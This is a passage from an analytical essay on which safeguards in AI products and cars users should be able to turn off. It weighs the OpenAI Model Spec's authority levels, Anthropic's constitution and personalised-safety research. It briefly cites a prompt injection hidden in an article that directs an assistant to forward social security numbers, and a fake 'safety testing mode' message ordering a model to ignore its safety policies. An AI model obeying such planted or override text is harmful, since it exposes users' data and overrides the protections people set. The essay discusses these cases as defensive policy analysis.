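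Others would remove serious dangers by design, because people have little attention to spare. Letting someone else control the off switch wouldn't have made Anthropic's paid testers read their prompts more carefully. Good design can also give users more freedom. An agent in a well-built sandbox can run hundreds of commands without asking, since none of them can reach anything valuable. This approach works less well when the danger and the benefit come from the same ability. For example, an agent that can't delete files can't clear out a full disk.

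One compromise is to turn safeguards on by default and make them take some effort to switch off. Most people then keep the protection, as over 60% of Sky's new customers did, and anyone with a good reason can still turn it off. A driver irritated by one beep would press a button to stop it but may not bother going through three menus, while a driver with a real need, such as one on a racetrack, will. But people who intend harm may also make the effort. Three menus would probably have done little to stop the Grok users who repeatedly sexualised real people's photographs.

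Someone qualified or accountable, such as an administrator, a teacher or a verified doctor, could control the switch instead. An administrator may know which databases an employee's agent can reach, and has to answer for a bad decision. But accountable people don't always protect those at risk, as the bus company's decision in *Scarangella* showed. Qualifications are also hard to check, so a company may check something easier, as Microsoft did when it rejected a start-up's request because the start-up's account was "Unmanaged".

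### When the user's choice isn't enough

A person's choice is a good reason to accept a risk if that person will bear the consequences, can recover from a mistake, is able to decide and knows the danger. It also matters whether they would lose anything worthwhile by keeping the safeguard. The case for a safeguard that users cannot switch off gets stronger as more of these conditions fail.

The clearest reason to make a protection mandatory is harm to third parties, because users can't consent for someone else. Safeguards against sexualised images of real people should therefore stay on, however well the user understands the setting. The same reason doesn't settle whether lane departure warnings should be permanent. A car that drifts across the centre line can kill people in another car, but a permanent warning would protect them only if the driver responded to it, and an annoyed driver may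 not.

When harm is permanent or very large, people can't learn from their mistakes. A user whose agent overwrites a draft will be more careful next time, but after a mass-casualty attack it is too late to be careful. The scale of that harm justifies a fixed rule against helping anyone build a biological weapon, even if nearly everyone who asks is a student or a novelist. Permanence alone is a weaker reason for a fixed rule, because people often delete files permanently on purpose. A backup protects users who delete the wrong folder and still lets people delete what they want.

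Some users can't give meaningful consent. Sexual roleplay with a 13-year-old is unacceptable even if the child asks for it or a parent allows it. But being 16 isn't enough reason to keep someone in study mode, because the likely harm is some poorly learned homework, and teenagers need practice in deciding when to ask for an answer. Adults can also temporarily lose the ability to weigh a risk. Someone who turns off a self-harm safeguard to work on a novel may be making a sound decision that day, but the safeguard could still be off during a crisis six months later.

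Users also can't accept a danger they don't know about. When the developer of a companion app has turned off the self-harm filter without users knowing, only a fixed minimum that the developer can't turn off protects them. In other cases it is enough to reveal the danger and let the user decide. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, a user pastes in an article about productivity that ends with an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant should point out the instruction and ask whether the user wants it carried out.

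We might let drivers turn off lane warnings but not emergency braking, although both guard against crashes that can kill other people, because the burden of false blocks differs. Emergency braking interrupts drivers far less, so most of them lose little if they can't turn it off. But a small burden doesn't justify forcing a safeguard on people if it prevents little harm. For example, there would be no reason to make adults use a filter that removes swear words from their private writing, even if it never made a mistake.

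We can make this comparison more exact. Removing the off switch changes what happens only to people who would have used it. Suppose that a share *p* of what the safeguard blocks for them is really harmful, that each harmful event does damage *H* and that each false block costs *C*. Removing the switch then does more good than harm if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

When Hu and colleagues used Microsoft's filter on both prompts and replies, it blocked about 18 useful replies for each harmful one. At that rate, the filter is worth using only if a harmful reply is at least 18 times as bad as the loss of a useful one. That is easy to believe of a reply that encourages suicide, but not of a crude joke. The ratio may differ among people who turn filters off, since they include both the professionals who get the most false blocks and the people with the worst intentions.

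A safeguard also has to work to be worth making compulsory, because removing the off switch makes it run more often but doesn't improve its catch rate. In the rough estimate for Claude Code, making permission prompts compulsory would raise the share of dangerous commands stopped from 10.2% to only 13.6%, while making the automatic check compulsory would raise it from about 67% to 89%.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line

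The October 2025 version of the Model Spec sorts rules and instructions into five levels of authority, and higher levels override lower ones.

| Level | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, in any conversation | No sexual content involving minors |
| System | OpenAI | No erotica or extreme gore, except in contexts such as medicine, history or art |
| Developer | The developer of the app | A maths tutor gives hints instead of solutions |
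| User | The developer or the user, by asking explicitly | No gratuitous insults |
| Guideline | The developer or the user, even by implication | No swearing |

A user who asks for comic insults about their own baldness gets them, and a user who asks for a realistic pirate gets swearing without having to request it. But a maths tutor instructed to give only hints should keep doing so even when a student tells it to ignore its instructions. ChatGPT's study hours are a weaker protection because a teenager can leave them.

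OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026, reorganised around five values that include minimising harm and faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it "philosophically and practically similar" to the previous version. The division of roles is also familiar. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their apps within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Individual rules may have moved to a different level, so the table is a better guide to OpenAI's approach than to its current rules.

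Root rules are unusually firm because they also bind OpenAI's own messages to the model. The root and system levels had equal authority until September 2025, when the company put root above system, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). In one of the Spec's examples, a system message announces a "safety testing mode" and tells the model to ignore all safety policies, but the model should still refuse to write sexual content about a minor. OpenAI can change a root rule only by rewriting the Spec, which outsiders can see.

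Many of these choices fit the criteria above. In 2025, OpenAI was considering how to let adults generate erotica, but it ruled out sexual deepfakes and revenge porn, which harm people who never agreed to them. It puts the rule against encouraging self-harm at root level, so adults can't turn that off either. The copyright rule is also at root level, but it is harder to explain by these criteria, because a model that prints a full song lyric does the songwriter limited financial harm, which a court can often put right. One of the Spec's stated goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational damage, so a company may also make a rule mandatory to protect itself.

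Two root rules require agents to stay within the limits they have agreed with the user and to keep side effects small and, where possible, reversible. For example, if a user asks an agent to delete old promotional emails, it should suggest archiving them instead. A user who turns off permission prompts in Codex therefore stops the requests for approval, but the model is still instructed to be careful. OpenAI also warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions can cause approval fatigue.

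Those instructions don't guarantee careful behaviour, because OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers got ChatGPT to break rules for teenagers that no setting can relax. Even when nobody can turn a rule off, someone has to measure how often it works.

OpenAI gives developers wide freedom, partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose customers. That is plausible, since users notice refusals, but the threat of losing customers works less well on apps that are too permissive, because the people harmed may not be customers.

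Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. When it announced its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and behaviour it wants from the model, the company said that rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw, so it prefers to give Claude reasons that the model can apply to new cases. It keeps "hard constraints" for some especially high-stakes behaviours Claude should never engage in, because firm rules are more predictable and easier to test.

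Apart from its hard constraints, the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 lets companies that deploy Claude adjust its default behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and lets users adjust it further within the limits those companies set. Companies cannot switch off a few protections for users, such as directing someone to emergency services when a life is at risk. Fixed protections like these suit dangers that users can't see, because users keep them without having to know how the company configured the app.

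A model that uses judgment can respond differently to a nurse asking about overdoses than to someone in distress asking the same question. The disadvantage is that nobody can predict exactly what a persuasive user will be able to change.

### A universal minimum beneath personal settings

Two research proposals would let a model's behaviour vary from person to person while keeping some protections the same for everyone.

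In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) objects to training models on an average of many people's preferences. If 60% of raters prefer directness and 40% prefer careful caveats, the model learns to be direct and serves the 40% badly. Gârbacea instead proposes "bounded personalization", in which style, tone and detail would follow each user's preferences. Sensitive topics and vulnerable users would need extra safeguards, such as showing users what the system has inferred about them and letting them correct it. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the handling of content that harms third parties would stay the same for everyone.

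Whether a protection should be optional depends on whether the behaviour mainly affects the user or also affects the outside world. This is close to the test of third-party harm, but it leaves unclear how to treat harm to the user. Gârbacea's summary table applies universal rules only to content that harms third parties, while the accompanying text also applies them to content that could harm users. The text's broader rule could stop an adult from choosing to read frank advice about a dangerous sport. Under the table's narrower rule, a teenager's protection from self-harm content would depend more on the extra safeguards for vulnerable users.

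Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built a system that adjusts an image generator's safeguards to each user. They sorted unsafe content into ten categories and let seven vary by user, including violence, sexuality, self-harm, hate and harassment. They left illegal content, intellectual property infringement and political content out of the personalised training because they judged that these need to be suppressed for everyone.

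To train the system, the researchers invented 1,000 users with different ages, religions and states of health, and had an AI model infer what each would tolerate. They then paired unsafe pictures with safer versions of the same scene. When a request called for the unsafe picture, they trained the system to produce the safer one if the user's profile banned the subject and the unsafe one if the profile allowed it. The training used 44,100 of these pairs and changed only a small add-on to the image generator, which made each image take about 6% longer and needed 16 kilobytes of storage per user. The system suppressed more unsafe content for users with restrictive profiles than earlier methods that treated everyone alike, and it relaxed its restrictions and produced better pictures for users with permissive profiles.

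So one model can apply many different limits, but the choice of which limits vary by user is questionable. The limit on harassment does, even though harassment has a victim and the person who asks for it shouldn't set the limit. The limit on sexual content also varies, so a sexualised picture of a real person would fall under the universal rules only if the system classed it as illegal. Political content is off limits for everyone, although much of it harms nobody. The profiles are another problem, because a product that copied this method would guess people's limits from traits such as religion and mental health. An ordinary settings page would let users choose their limits without revealing those traits.

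### Objections to fixed safeguards

Users can't switch off a fixed safeguard when it blocks something harmless. Lei and colleagues give the example of a medical educator who needs accurate pictures of anatomy, which a general filter might flag as explicit, while a parent may want a much stricter filter than the standard one, so no single threshold can suit both. This is a good argument against making a filter mandatory for a broad subject such as sex or violence, but a weaker one against making a narrow rule mandatory. For example, a rule against sexualising photographs of real people needn't block anatomical pictures, provided the filter can tell the two apart.

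Professionals may still need material that looks dangerous, and one solution is to base exceptions on the task instead of the person. The Model Spec tells models to translate, summarise or classify most restricted material that the user supplies, as long as they add nothing harmful to it. OpenAI reasons that this adds little risk, since the user already has the material. A lawyer can therefore get a summary of violent evidence without proving that they are a lawyer. The exception doesn't cover sexual content involving minors. It also doesn't help a doctor who needs new information, so some professionals will still need approved access. That approval should depend on their work, not their type of account.

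Many people will also object to a few companies setting limits for everyone. OpenAI shares some of this concern. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that if the company's models chose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI therefore tries to have few hard rules and more adjustable defaults. The law professor Yuval Shany credits Anthropic with being unusually open about its rules, but points out that they generally put the company's interests ahead of those of users and the businesses that deploy Claude, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

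Even if users could adjust every protection, the company would still have influence because it would choose the defaults, and Sky's figures show how much difference a default can make. But people can reject a default and can't reject a fixed rule, so a fixed rule needs a better justification. Gârbacea suggests setting the limits through open deliberation and letting people contest them, much as legal systems make rules for people with different values. OpenAI publishes its rules and invites comments, but its own staff approve the final text. Where third parties could be harmed, legislators have a better claim than the company to set the limits, as they did with the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes.

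Some evidence suggests that rigid safeguards drive people to remove all protection. For example, frustrated Codex users switch to Full Access mode. Suppose a product has four equally valuable safeguards, and some users want to turn off one of them. If the product lets them, they keep three-quarters of their protection. If it doesn't, those who stay keep all of it, and those who leave for an unprotected tool lose all of it. Making the safeguard mandatory therefore increases these users' total protection only if fewer than a quarter of them leave.

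In general, making a safeguard mandatory is worthwhile only if the share of objectors who leave is smaller than the safeguard's share of the total protection. If a safeguard prevents 80% of the harm, making it mandatory is worthwhile unless at least 80% of the people who object to it leave, but for one that prevents 5%, the threshold is only 5%. This is a reason to make only the most valuable protections mandatory and to give every other safeguard its own switch, so that people annoyed by one don't have to turn off the rest.

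### Applying the criteria

The table applies the criteria to six safeguards from earlier sections. The answers are judgments, and better evidence about false blocks could change several of them.

| Safeguard | Harm to third parties | Permanent or very large harm | User unable to consent | Hidden danger | Cost of false blocks | Who should be able to turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Often | High | The user, with fixed protections underneath |
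| Emergency braking | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes | Low if accurate | Nobody, or the driver for one trip |
| Lane alerts | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely | High | The driver |
| Teen protections | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | Often | Moderate | A parent for some, nobody for the rest |
| Developer filters | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Varies by app | The developer, above a fixed minimum |
| Block on sexualised images of real people | Yes | Yes | No | No | Low compared with the harm | Nobody |

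Permission prompts meet several of the criteria but are a poor choice for a mandatory safeguard, because they take up a lot of attention and stop very little. It makes more sense to require protections that work without prompts. For example, an agent that can reach other people's data could always run with backups and restricted login details, even if its user never sees a prompt. Auto mode's list of actions it never approves is a step in this direction, though it is not a mandatory safeguard.

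For emergency braking, the choice between the American and European rules depends mainly on how often the brakes engage without reason.

Parents should be able to change some of a product's teen protections but not others. A parent can reasonably decide when a teenager uses a chatbot or whether it creates images, but no parent should be able to permit sexual roleplay.

The hardest question about developer filters is which protections belong in the fixed minimum. Gemini's always-on protections cover child exploitation and dangerous weapons but leave the self-harm filter to the developer. In an app open to the public, that filter meets most of the criteria because the harm can be fatal, some users will be children or in crisis, and no user can see the setting. There is a good case for requiring developers to show why their app needs the filter off and what will protect users instead before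 they can disable it. A hospital's internal tool for trained staff could qualify, while a companion app whose developer wanted darker conversations probably couldn't.
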